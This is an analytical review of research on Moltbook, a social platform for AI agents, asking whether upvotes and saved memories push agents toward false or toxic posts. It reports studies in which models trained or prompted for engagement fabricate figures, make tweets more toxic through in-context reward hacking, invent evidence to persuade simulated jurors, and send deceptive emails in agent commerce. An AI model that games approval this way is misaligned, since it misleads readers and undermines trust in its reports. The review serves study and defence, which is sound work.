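Some of the more striking results are also due in large part to the agents' instructions. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55% to 65% of agents went along with an opinion that they were told they privately opposed, but they were also prompted to share their thoughts "while fitting in". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises a related shortcut, in which researchers write into the prompt that ten other agents chose B. In its redesigned test, an agent has to talk to the others and work out what they think.

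That criticism is fair for experiments about conversation, but it applies less to votes, because a vote count on Moltbook also reaches an agent as a bare number in its context. The experiments are artificial in that researchers always show the agent the number, while an agent on Moltbook has to ask for it.

### What memory can do

Several studies from 2026 suggest that an agent's saved notes and session history can affect it more than its owner's instructions do.

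The clearest example comes from *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), in which 50 agents with memories were activated at regular intervals and exchanged messages. In separate runs, the researchers gave each of two agents the other's memory and conversation history but left its persona prompt unchanged. Over the next 24 hours, each agent behaved like the one whose memory it had received. One of the two had already stopped acting, and the agent given its memory stayed inactive too.

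Inactivity is probably an easy trait to pass on, and the main comparison uses only one pair. Memory and conversation history also moved together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Still, it raises doubts about how long a fixed SOUL.md file can keep an agent's behavior steady, and the agents that Ming Li and colleagues found steady had at most twelve days of history.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) offers similar evidence. The researchers let agents edit their own self-descriptions and build up 50 memories, then restored the original descriptions. The agents' output stayed almost as far from its starting point as it had been before the restoration (a ratio of about 0.98 for GPT-4o mini). The researchers think the remaining memories may be responsible, but they did only one run and had not yet separated the possible causes. Restoring an old SOUL.md file may therefore not return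 an agent to its earlier behavior.

Saved preferences can also affect unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories that suggested traits such as impatience or concern about cost, then set them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The models made inappropriate choices in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant memories did not fully solve the problem.

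None of these studies gave agents memories of votes, but they show that a note such as "posts about memory loss do well" could have a lasting effect on what an agent writes. Whether agents on Moltbook often save such notes is unknown.

### A test with random votes

Researchers could assign votes at random to separate the effect of a score from the effect of whatever earned it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this with human comments in 2013. According to Hashemi and colleagues, one arbitrary positive rating was enough to cause herding in that study. That result concerns the people who rated a comment next, so to test whether agents adapt, researchers would have to track what an agent writes after its own posts receive random votes.

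*Good Question!* (2026), one of two recent experiments on how upvotes affect people, gave random upvotes to questions on a website and tracked the people who had asked them. By twelve weeks, the effect on how much they asked had weakened, but the upvotes still affected how much they answered other people's questions. The upvotes also made a question more visible and so more likely to get an answer, and the researchers think getting help mattered more in the long run than the vote itself.

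*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards, some with praise for a particular quality such as logical argument. The awards left the content of the users' later posts mostly unchanged. Agents that ignored their upvotes might therefore not differ much from people in this respect.

The closest experiment with agents is in *OASIS* (2024), a simulator of social networks. The researchers boosted some false posts, pushed others down and left the rest alone. With 100 agents, neither change had an effect. With 10,000, agents disagreed more in their comments on the posts that had been pushed down, but the boost still had no effect. As in the 2013 experiment, the researchers measured how others reacted. They did not track what the agents who wrote the posts went on to write.

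To test whether agents adapt to upvotes, researchers could give each agent a private copy of a forum, filled with the same recorded posts. If the agents normally write both confessions and how-to guides, a coin toss for each agent could decide which type earns 20 upvotes and which earns one. After a few weeks, the researchers would compare how many confessions the two groups write, those who got more upvotes for confessions and those who got more for guides. Because the coin toss assigns the groups at random, any difference beyond chance must come from the votes. The votes would not change the order of the feed or the replies, so they could not work by making posts more visible.

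The agents' instructions should not mention winning votes. In *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), the prompt includes each simulated agent's best-scoring round and states that its only goal is to increase its rewards, so an agent that adapts is following instructions. The researchers would also need to keep the model and SOUL.md fixed. Otherwise, changes an owner made in response to the votes could be mistaken for the agent's own.

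The test would be more useful if it varied whether scores appear automatically or the agent has to look them up, and whether the agent has saved notes. If agents adapted only when the scores appeared automatically, a small change to Moltbook's interface or to a popular checklist could start a feedback loop that does not exist now.

A few hundred agents could be enough for the experiment. If every post were independent, researchers would need about 1,560 posts per group to distinguish a 55% share of confessions from a 50% share, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Posts by the same agent resemble each other, so the real number is higher. With 20 posts per agent and a correlation of 0.1 between them, researchers would need about 230 agents per group. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take fewer than 60 agents per group. The thirteen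 agents that Wilson and colleagues ran would be too few to detect either difference.

A second stage could put the agents on a shared forum, where their posts and votes would affect each other. That would test the whole loop, but the agents would no longer be independent evidence. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with identical copies of an agent. After social interaction, their scores on a short personality questionnaire had shifted by about 1.7 points in one scenario and 1.6 in the other, compared with 0.8 and 0.7 in a control condition. Most of the shift was not specifically social, since it was already about 1.4 in both scenarios in the condition that the researchers subtract to isolate the social effect. Even so, a thousand agents on one forum are closer to one observation than to a thousand, so researchers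 would need several separate forums for each voting rule, like the eight populations per condition that Hashemi and colleagues used.

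## Whether writing for engagement makes posts false or harmful

If agents or their owners do respond to votes, the effect depends on which posts get votes. Votes could teach agents to write clearer guides as easily as to invent stories. In experiments with simulated readers, models often made up more information after researchers trained them to win likes or arguments. Models that repeatedly rewrote a tweet to raise its engagement usually made it more toxic. The best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from one small model. Another small model became more accurate by the same measure after the same training. None of these experiments took place on an agent platform.

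### Training a model on likes

In October 2025, El and Zou published the experiment behind the 188.6% figure. They trained models to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts, and the posts are the closest to what agents write on a forum. The training had five steps:

1. The model reads a news article and writes a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". It writes out its reasoning first, which readers don't see.
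2. It does the same again, which gives two competing posts about one article.
3. Twenty simulated readers compare the posts. GPT-4o mini plays all of them, each time with a different character description. Each reader writes down its thoughts and picks the post it would like.
4. The researchers keep the post that most readers chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other.
5. After doing this for 1,024 articles, they fine-tune the model on the winners.

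This method is called rejection fine-tuning. It adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(*m_y* | *a*)]

Here *a* is the article, *m_y* is the winning text, π_θ(*m_y* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes that text after reading the article, and E is the average over all the articles. The loss falls as the winners become more probable. If the model becomes twice as likely to write a particular winner, that winner's term falls by ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula has no term for accuracy, so the model is trained to imitate a winning post even if it contains invented details.

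The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the readers wrote about the two posts:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[Σ log π_θ(*t_i* | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

In this formula, *t_i* is the comment of reader *i*, the sum runs over all 20 readers, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two posts, and λ is the weight of the extra task, set to 1 here. The extra term doesn't change which posts the model imitates. It is meant to help the model write better posts by teaching it to predict why readers liked a post. On Moltbook, upvotes roughly correspond to the readers' choices and comments to their reasons.

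El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each round of training took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so an individual owner could do it.

### The social media results

For the test, the models wrote posts about 1,024 new articles. Simulated readers chose between the trained and untrained models' posts, and GPT-4o checked the posts for two faults. The table shows how far the trained model's win rate was above 50%, and the percentage of posts with each fault.

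| Model | Wins above 50% | Disinformation | Encouraging unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 points | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 points | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 points | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.43 points | 5.53% | 1.37% |

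The abstract, which also appears in the 2026 programme of the machine learning conference ICML, reports the 188.6% rise alongside a "7.5% engagement boost". El and Zou mean that readers preferred the trained Qwen's post 57.5% of the time, not that it got 7.5% more likes.

With training, Qwen's disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, while Llama's fell from about 80 posts to 57. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama did before or after. The abstract also reports a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour, but that is about three more posts in 1,024 and could easily be chance.

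The results are more uniform across all three tasks. The faults became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons (five measures, two models and two training methods). The two exceptions are Llama's disinformation scores on social media.

One news article reported a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, it reported 80 dead. El and Zou count this as fabrication because the article doesn't contain that number, though a human writer might have rounded 78 to 80.

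The example also shows that the measure is narrow. GPT-4o looked only for numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the article. It would miss an invented quotation or a false account of who planted the bomb, and it would flag a correct figure that Qwen had learned elsewhere. The measure would also rise if training taught Qwen to cite more statistics, even if each one were as reliable as before. The untrained model, for example, could not get the death toll wrong because it left it out. El and Zou don't report how many figures the posts contained.

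Invented figures can explain at most about a third of Qwen's 7.5-point gain in win rate. They appeared in 4.79% of its posts after text feedback, so even if every reader had preferred those posts, they would have added at most 2.4 points (half of 4.79). At least 5.1 points must have come from posts with no added figures. Those posts may have contained other falsehoods, or they may just have been livelier.

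### A second audience and a missing control

El and Zou took the simulated readers' biographies from a collection of character profiles. The two samples in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The researchers then repeated the experiment with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

With the new readers, text feedback again made both models more popular, by 5.7 points for Qwen and 5.8 for Llama. But the faults became more common in only 13 of the 20 comparisons, including 2 of the 8 on social media. El and Zou conclude that populist language and misleading sales claims are robust effects, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement depend more on the audience. They suggest that disinformation may appeal to worldviews and life experiences, which are included in a biography but not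 in a list of demographic traits.

Chance is another possible explanation. The untrained models hadn't learned from either audience, so their disinformation rates should have been about the same in both experiments. But Qwen's was 1.66% in the first and 2.70% in the second, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. After text feedback, Qwen's rate was 4.79% in both experiments, a rise of 188.6% in the first and 77.4% in the second. Llama's drop in the first experiment, from 7.78% to 5.53%, is hardly larger than the difference between its two untrained rates.

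Training with text feedback probably increased Qwen's disinformation, though the increase is closer to a doubling than a tripling if the two rates for the untrained model are averaged. The evidence that rejection fine-tuning increases disinformation is weaker, because Qwen's rate rose with the first audience and fell slightly with the second.

El and Zou also report no control that separates the effect of choosing winners from the effect of fine-tuning itself, such as a third copy of each model fine-tuned on posts picked at random. Some of the change may therefore have nothing to do with what readers liked. In the sales task, for instance, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's win rate by only 0.08 points, but misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. When Brach and colleagues fine-tuned a model on social media posts without selecting for votes, it also became less truthful. Their training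 text was very different, though, because El and Zou's models learned from their own writing.

El and Zou address the concern about simulated readers with a small test on people. Participants saw 49 pairs of sales pitches, one from a trained model and one from the same model before training, and chose the one that made them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal carries over to people, at least for sales. The test did not include social media posts, and El and Zou did not check whether people preferred the pitches that contained false claims. They acknowledge that real users might recognize fabrication and punish it.

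They also argue that simulated customers are realistic in markets where AI agents do the buying. The same argument applies to Moltbook, where language models cast most of the votes. But the agents there run on many different models, and few are likely to be role-playing characters such as Dorothy.

Two other limits matter for feedback loops. El and Zou trained each model only once, and the models were small. On a platform, a trained model's posts would go back into the feed and compete for votes again. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, which played the readers, but it gained little on social media. Its win rate with the first audience rose by 1.66 points with rejection fine-tuning and fell by 1 point with text feedback. El and Zou give no disinformation figures for it.

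### Rewriting tweets without training

Agents on Moltbook rarely get new weights, so a test without training is closer to their situation. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt reported one in their 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose, and "in-context" means that this results from what the model reads, not from changes to its weights. They had GPT-4 rewrite tweets over several rounds to get more engagement, and the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic.

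Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the test with the same tweet topics and more models. Toxicity tended to rise over successive rewrites in 54.5% of series with GPT-3.5, 76% with GPT-4, 68.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B.

If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half of the series, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is close to chance, while the other three are clearly higher. However, the measure counts how often toxicity rose, not by how much, so a tweet that went from polite to slightly sarcastic would count the same as one that ended in abuse. GPT-3.5 also judged how engaging the tweets were, so the models may have adapted only to its judgments of what people enjoy.

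Wan and colleagues also tested a setup much closer to an agent platform. Several agents wrote tweets, GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging one, and all the agents saw it before writing again. Toxicity rose in 68.9% of series with GPT-4 and in 50% with GPT-3.5, the rate expected by chance. The researchers say competition strongly reinforced harm, but both figures are lower than those for agents working alone, so there is no sign that competition made things worse.

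A judge's scores can also stop matching quality even when nothing toxic appears. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays five times using feedback and scores from a second copy of itself. The judge's scores went up and stayed up, but human graders thought the essays got worse in the last round. Grammar kept improving, while depth, detail and style levelled off or declined. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap between the judge's and humans' scores was smaller, and the human scores also rose towards the end.

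The difference between the judge's scores and the human ones was statistically significant only when the writer and the judge had seen the same number of earlier drafts and comments. This is mildly reassuring for Moltbook, where an agent that votes on a post usually knows nothing about the writer's earlier drafts. It would be less reassuring if many of the voters ran on the writer's model and shared its preferences.

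### More training and longer contests

The strongest evidence that training for approval produces false claims comes from a simulated courtroom. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used over a thousand criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A model playing the prosecutor had three turns to persuade a model playing a juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any claim the list didn't support as a fabrication.

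The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief in conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting:

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 *r_f*

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting, μ₃ is the probability after the third turn, and *r_f* is the formatting score. After each of 100 batches of trials, the researchers adjusted the model's weights to make high-reward arguments more likely. This is much closer to a continuing loop than El and Zou's single round.

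When the juror was stubborn, with a starting belief of 10%, training raised the average change in belief to 0.86 for both models. Qwen3-4B had started at 0.49 and the larger Qwen3-8B at 0.37. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. When the juror was neutral, with a starting belief of 50%, Qwen3-4B made false claims in 73% of trials by the end of training, compared with nearly all trials with the stubborn juror. Readers who are hard to persuade may therefore lead models to fabricate more.

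After the courtroom training, the models also made up more claims when trying to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. If training on forum upvotes had a similar effect, an agent might also make up more claims in its work for its owner, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Some of the false claims seem to have been mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues showed the models fabricated claims and asked whether they were true. Models accepted the same fabricated claims as fact more often as their training progressed. They also made this error more often when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately.

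The courtroom differs from a forum because the prosecutor had to argue for conviction however weak the evidence was, while an agent on a forum can usually pick another subject if it has little to say about one.

Newer and stronger models also make false claims under competition, even without training for it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed agents that traded with each other over long periods for separate owners. It classified 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. The more capable models were no more honest than the rest. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one, so deception could spread through replies even if agents ignored votes. But the rate of misaligned emails fell over time, whereas a runaway loop would have raised it. The agents were also writing to get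 good deals, which is a clearer reason to lie than gaining a few upvotes.

### When engagement and accuracy conflict

Engagement and accuracy conflict when a false detail attracts votes and few readers can tell that it is false. The design of El and Zou's experiment made false details hard for readers to spot. The readers' instructions mention only the two posts, not the article, so readers had no direct way to check a detail such as a death toll.

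A small share of careful readers can remove the advantage of inventing details. Suppose an invented detail makes each reader 10% more likely to vote for a post, but readers who notice the invention don't vote for it. If a share *q* of readers notice, the post gets 1.1 × (1 − *q*) times as many votes as an honest version, so the invention loses votes once *q* passes 1/11, or about 9%. If the detail made readers 50% more likely to vote, the threshold would be one third. These thresholds would be lower if readers who noticed also downvoted the post, but agents on Moltbook hardly ever downvote.

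Readers can check claims in some kinds of posts much more easily than in others. An agent that follows a setup guide finds out quickly if the commands don't work. No reader can check a story about what an agent did for its owner last night, and Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share such stories. Votes are therefore more likely to reward accuracy in warnings about dangerous software and setup guides than in confessions and anecdotes.

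The choice of subject matters too. All of El and Zou's posts had to be about a given article, so a model could make its post stand out only through presentation or invention. An agent that can write about anything could look for something true that is also surprising. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 courtroom trials and found that logical argument was also associated with larger changes in belief, although misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies with the strongest links. If inventing evidence is easier, training a model only on the outcome does not steer it towards logic.

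Data from Chirper suggest that whether engagement encourages toxic posts depends on how the feedback loop works. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* scored each post's engagement by adding up its likes, views and comments. Among agents that posted toxic content, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. On average, toxic agents got slightly more engagement than other agents (0.2 standard deviations).

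Most toxic agents would therefore become a little more polite if they learned from their own scores. But an owner who kept the agents with the highest engagement and switched off the rest would end up with more toxic agents, even if toxicity wasn't what made them popular. The same votes could make the site less toxic or more toxic, depending on whether the agents or their owners respond to them.

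### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to tell an agent to be honest, which takes one line in its SOUL.md file. This was not enough in El and Zou's experiment, where the model was told from the start to stay faithful to the facts. Instructions seem to work better when the model's weights stay fixed.

Wan and colleagues compared three defences of this kind on the tweet task. The first was a prompt to put safety ahead of the task. The second had the model check its own output for harm. The third, their own method, LCO, has the model list three to five safety rules for the task, write several versions of the text, and combine or rephrase them. GPT-4o then picks the best version, or stops the task if none is safe. The table shows how often toxicity rose over a series of rewrites.

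| Model | No defence | Safety-first prompt | Self-check | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 58.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 57.9% | 52.6% |

LCO did best with GPT-4 and Llama, but the simple prompt beat it with GPT-3.5 and Qwen. Differences of a few points probably mean little, since the Llama percentages seem to be based on only about 20 series. With GPT-4, most of LCO's benefit came from listing the rules, which alone reduced the figure to 41.7%. But when GPT-3.5 used only the rules, the engagement scores of its tweets no longer rose consistently.

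The full method is expensive for an agent that runs every half hour. In a separate set of tasks with software tools, the recommended version of LCO used 4,890 tokens per task instead of 1,030, made about 24 model calls instead of five, and took 9.3 seconds instead of 2.6. An owner who has already switched to a cheap model for heartbeats probably won't want to pay nearly five times as much for more polite posts.

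Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor instructions defining 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable strategies. Before the models were trained for persuasion, these instructions reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Adding fine-tuning on clean examples from GPT-5.4 mini increased the reductions to 45% and 16%. Most of the benefit disappeared during persuasion training. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument.

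Extra training in recognising fabrications made the models almost perfect at identifying false claims, but they used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. An agent may therefore answer accurately when its owner asks it to check its facts, and still publish false posts.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable strategy that appeared in a trial:

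*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 *r_f* − 0.3 Σ *x_k*

Here *x_k* is 1 if the prosecutor used unacceptable strategy *k* and 0 if not. The prosecutor still gains overall from a lie that raises the juror's belief by 0.4, but not from one that raises it by 0.2. Together with the strategy definitions, the penalty reduced the use of unacceptable strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Adding the clean examples increased the reductions to 72% and 61%.

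The penalty and the definitions reduced how much persuasiveness the models gained from training. With both, training increased the change in the juror's belief by about 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% with neither. The clean examples recovered some of the loss, mainly for the larger model, which then improved by 49%. An owner would have to give up some karma for honesty, and might lose out to owners who don't make that trade.

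The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. This may be partly because it counts each strategy only once per trial, so invented claims after the first add no further penalty. Penalising every false claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues did not try this. The same model acted as the juror, detected the forbidden strategies during training and measured the final results, so some of the improvement could come from arguments that the model fails to recognise as misleading.

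An owner who fine-tunes on popular posts could apply the equivalent of a penalty by removing false posts from the winners before training. This would have removed very little training material in El and Zou's experiment, because only about 2% of the untrained Qwen's posts and 8% of Llama's contained added figures. El and Zou suggest using checks like theirs during training but warn that no set of checks can catch every kind of harm. Checking posts would be harder still on Moltbook, because many have no source article to check against.

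Companies that offer fine-tuning can also refuse to train a model on certain material. OpenAI's service rejected the election speeches El and Zou submitted as training data, calling them unsafe, but accepted their social media posts and sales pitches. Even a stricter policy would not stop an agent's owner from downloading a model and training it themselves.

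## What decides which posts get attention

A false or harmful post can do more damage if the platform shows it to far more readers than other posts. On Moltbook a few posts get most of the attention, but there is little evidence that false or harmful posts get more than their share. Attention could go to the best posts, to whichever posts the feed lists first, or to posts that got early votes by luck and then drew more because of them. Researchers cannot easily tell these causes apart by observing the site. In one large simulation, a post's place in the feed mattered far more than whose name was on it.

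Researchers measure attention on Moltbook by counting comments and upvotes. These counts miss agents that read a post without commenting or upvoting, and some of the largest scores probably didn't come from readers.

### How unequal attention is and how fast it fades

De Marzo and colleagues found that comments per post on Moltbook have a heavy tail, meaning very large discussions are rare but far more common than they would be if comment counts clustered around an average. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number with a given comment count falls roughly in proportion to that count raised to the power 2.22, so posts with over 1,000 comments are about one-seventeenth as common as posts with over 100 (10^1.22 ≈ 17). Earlier research on Reddit found exponents of 1.7 to 1.9, which would make posts with over 1,000 comments between one-fifth and one-eighth as common. Among large discussions,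 very large ones are therefore rarer on Moltbook than on Reddit.

The shape of the tail is weak evidence of its cause. A power law, the curve described above, can arise when posts attract comments in proportion to the comments they already have. But a clean power law fits only the launch period. Over the full eight months, a lognormal curve fits better, and that shape can arise when many random factors multiply together, which could include a post's quality, timing and place in the feed.

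Attention also fades quickly. The 1/*t* rule mentioned earlier, where *t* is the post's age, is approximate. De Marzo and colleagues fitted an exponent of −1.23 to the growth in comments, so a post gains comments about one-seventeenth as fast at ten hours as at one hour, instead of one-tenth as fast. Under an exact 1/*t* rule, a post's comment count would keep rising slowly forever, but under the steeper rule it levels off.

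Engagement with a Moltbook post levels off within a day. Researchers followed about 740,000 posts for 72 hours and found that the average post had 98.3% of its comments and 99.4% of its upvotes by hour 24. The factors that decide which posts succeed must therefore act on the first day.

De Marzo and colleagues nevertheless warn that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach every agent through a few highly connected ones. They rely on a result about networks in which some members have so many links that even a barely contagious infection keeps spreading. Their data don't show that Moltbook is such a network. They measured comments per post, not who reads whom, and the lognormal curve that best fits their data has too thin a tail for the result to hold strictly.

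### Why upvotes lag behind comments

On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments as another gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it gets about 6.2 times as many. Average upvotes there grow with the number of comments to the power 0.79, so upvotes per comment fall by 38% with each tenfold increase in comments.

De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected all of them. If one were right, its test should have brought the exponent close to 1.

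| Possible explanation | Test | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Large discussions draw more downvotes | Subtract downvotes from upvotes | 0.79 |
| Votes follow the author's standing | Compare authors with similar karma | 0.91 (low karma), 0.84 (middle), 0.67 (high) |
| Votes stop arriving before comments do | Compare posts at the same age | 0.66 to 0.68 |
| Arguments attract replies but no votes | Separate contentious discussions from agreeable ones | 0.79 (contentious), 0.75 (agreeable) |

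The karma test is less reliable than the others because an author's karma includes votes on the post being studied, so grouping authors by karma partly groups posts by their votes. The same overlap inflates the rank correlation between a post's upvotes and its author's karma (0.48), which is higher than the correlation between upvotes and the size of the discussion (0.32). Follower counts don't have this direct overlap, and their correlation with upvotes is nearly as high as karma's (0.46), though a popular post may also bring its author followers.

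One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that some agents comment many times on the same post but should be able to upvote it only once. *Form Without Function* found that in about 11% of threads with comments, one agent other than the post's author had written at least five comments. If such agents are more common in large threads, the number of comments will grow faster than the number of upvotes, even if every agent that comments also votes. Counting distinct commenters instead of comments would show how much of the gap comes from repeat commenting.

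Because comments and upvotes diverge, it matters which one a feed ranks by. One post in *Form Without Function* had 99,463 comments by the site's own count and two upvotes. It would be at the top of a feed ranked by comments and far down one ranked by upvotes. Agents with negative karma averaged 63 comments per post, well above the site's average. The study attributes this to provocative accounts that set off waves of automated replies. Ranking by comments would therefore come much closer than ranking by upvotes to the amplification that critics fear.

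### Whether votes follow quality

*Form Without Function* argues that votes don't reflect quality, partly on the grounds that agents rarely vote, with 53.9% of posts receiving no upvotes. Downvotes on posts equaled 0.6% of upvotes in the site's first 40 days, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes.

To test the role of quality, the researchers checked whether a post's features predicted its upvotes. Upvotes had a correlation of 0.063 with the number of words and 0.018 with whether the post contained a link. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so length accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in upvotes. The number of comments, with a correlation of 0.317, accounts for about 10%. The researchers' explanation is that early upvotes make a post more visible in the feed, where it attracts comments and then more upvotes. This is plausible,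 but the correlation could also arise because good posts attract both comments and upvotes.

Length and links are poor measures of quality, since a short post can be more accurate than a long one. A single correlation is also a poor summary when a few posts have thousands of votes and most have none. The study's own figures suggest that content matters more than the study concludes. Of posts with at least 500 words, 84.8% drew some response, compared with 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer.

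Part of that gap probably comes from spam. Automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of the posts in m/general, the largest community, and so about 40% of all posts on the site. These posts are very short, and other agents mostly seem to have ignored them. If so, attention on Moltbook did filter crudely for quality, by separating this spam from other posts. Word counts can't show whether it also separated accurate posts from invented ones.

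The study's more direct evidence on harmful content comes from the ten accounts with the most posts and comments that a classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. Together they received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, which the researchers read as a failure to penalise bad behaviour. But these accounts wrote a great deal, and their totals work out to about 0.3 upvotes per post or comment, compared with about 0.9 across all authors in that analysis. The comparison is imperfect, because comments earn far fewer votes than posts and the ten accounts may have written mostly comments. Still, it gives no reason to think that harmful material did better than the rest.

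Many agents may have skipped voting because they weren't specifically told to vote. The researchers used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to show that voting was only a general recommendation until about March 1, when it was added to the checklist that agents run on each visit. They report that agents then began to follow the new instruction, citing a rise in the share of comments with an upvote from 4.4% to 4.8%. Over the same days, the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The data cover only four days after the change, so neither shift is strong evidence of its effect.

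In later data, only about 18% of the posts that De Marzo and colleagues followed for 72 hours had no upvotes. The lower share could reflect the new checklist, less token spam or a more committed group of remaining agents. The claim that most Moltbook posts get no votes describes the site's first weeks better than its later months.

### What a Gini coefficient of 0.99 means

Upvotes on Moltbook were distributed much more unequally across accounts than posts were. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied about 20,000 posts from the first twelve days. They found a Gini coefficient of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, for the upvotes that accounts received, and 0.601 for the number of posts that accounts wrote.

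A high coefficient can mean that a few posts have enormous scores, that most have nothing, or both. Zeros have a simple effect. If a share *z* of posts has no votes, and the Gini coefficient among the remaining posts is *G*₊, the coefficient for all posts is

*G* = *z* + (1 − *z*) *G*₊.

Suppose two posts have no votes and two have five each. The posts with votes have equal counts, so *G*₊ is 0, but the overall coefficient is 0.5.

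*Form Without Function* reports a coefficient of 0.776 for upvotes on posts. The 53.9% of posts with no upvotes would produce a coefficient of 0.539 even if all the others had identical scores. Solving the formula gives a *G*₊ of about 0.51, so inequality among the posts that got any votes is considerable but far from extreme. For votes on comments, where 97.3% have none, the coefficient must be at least 0.973 however votes are spread among the rest, so it mainly shows that agents rarely vote on comments. The study also reports a coefficient of 0.986 for how unevenly posts are spread over communities, which is not a measure of votes.

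The coefficient of 0.992 is due almost entirely to a handful of very high scores. Accounts with no upvotes don't explain it, because the median account in that sample had nine. When Price and colleagues removed the 16 accounts with the most upvotes, the coefficient fell to 0.837, and when they removed the top 151 it fell to 0.786. Their conclusion that extreme inequality doesn't depend on a few outliers is fair for a coefficient around 0.8, but not for one of 0.992.

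### Scores too large to be real

The highest-scoring post in the sample has 886,840 upvotes. *Form Without Function* covers the same dates plus another month, but its highest score is 7,858. The two studies can't both be describing ordinary votes on the same set of posts.

The upvote totals conflict as well. The averages that Price and colleagues give for early and late arrivals imply about 4.4 million upvotes for the authors they could identify. Another 16 posts, whose authors were missing from the data, had just over 2 million upvotes, or about 127,000 each. *Form Without Function* counted only 3.16 million upvotes in a collection with 65 times as many posts. Total scores should rise as a site grows, so either someone corrected the scores between the two crawls or the highest-scoring posts had disappeared.

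Even at the launch peak, only about 124,000 agents posted or commented in a week. If each account voted once, the post's 886,840 votes would have required all of those agents and some 760,000 other accounts that only voted. This is possible, since Moltbook had more than a million registered accounts. But the site didn't limit registrations, so one person with a script could have created accounts and used them to vote. A fault that counted repeated votes by the same account would produce the same result, and in either case the total wouldn't be a sign that agents liked the post.

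Karma has similar problems. *Form Without Function* reports that the agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. Even if each post had matched the highest score in the study, the four would have earned only 31,432 points. The other 200,000 or so would have to come from upvotes on comments, but all 6.7 million comments received only 851,483 upvotes. The researchers conclude that somebody allocated the karma from outside.

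Deleted posts could explain both puzzles. If Moltbook removed posts with inflated scores but left the posters' karma alone, a later crawl would find modest scores on the remaining posts and a few accounts with karma that no visible activity could explain. Nobody has confirmed this, but checking Moltbook's records of deleted posts would settle it.

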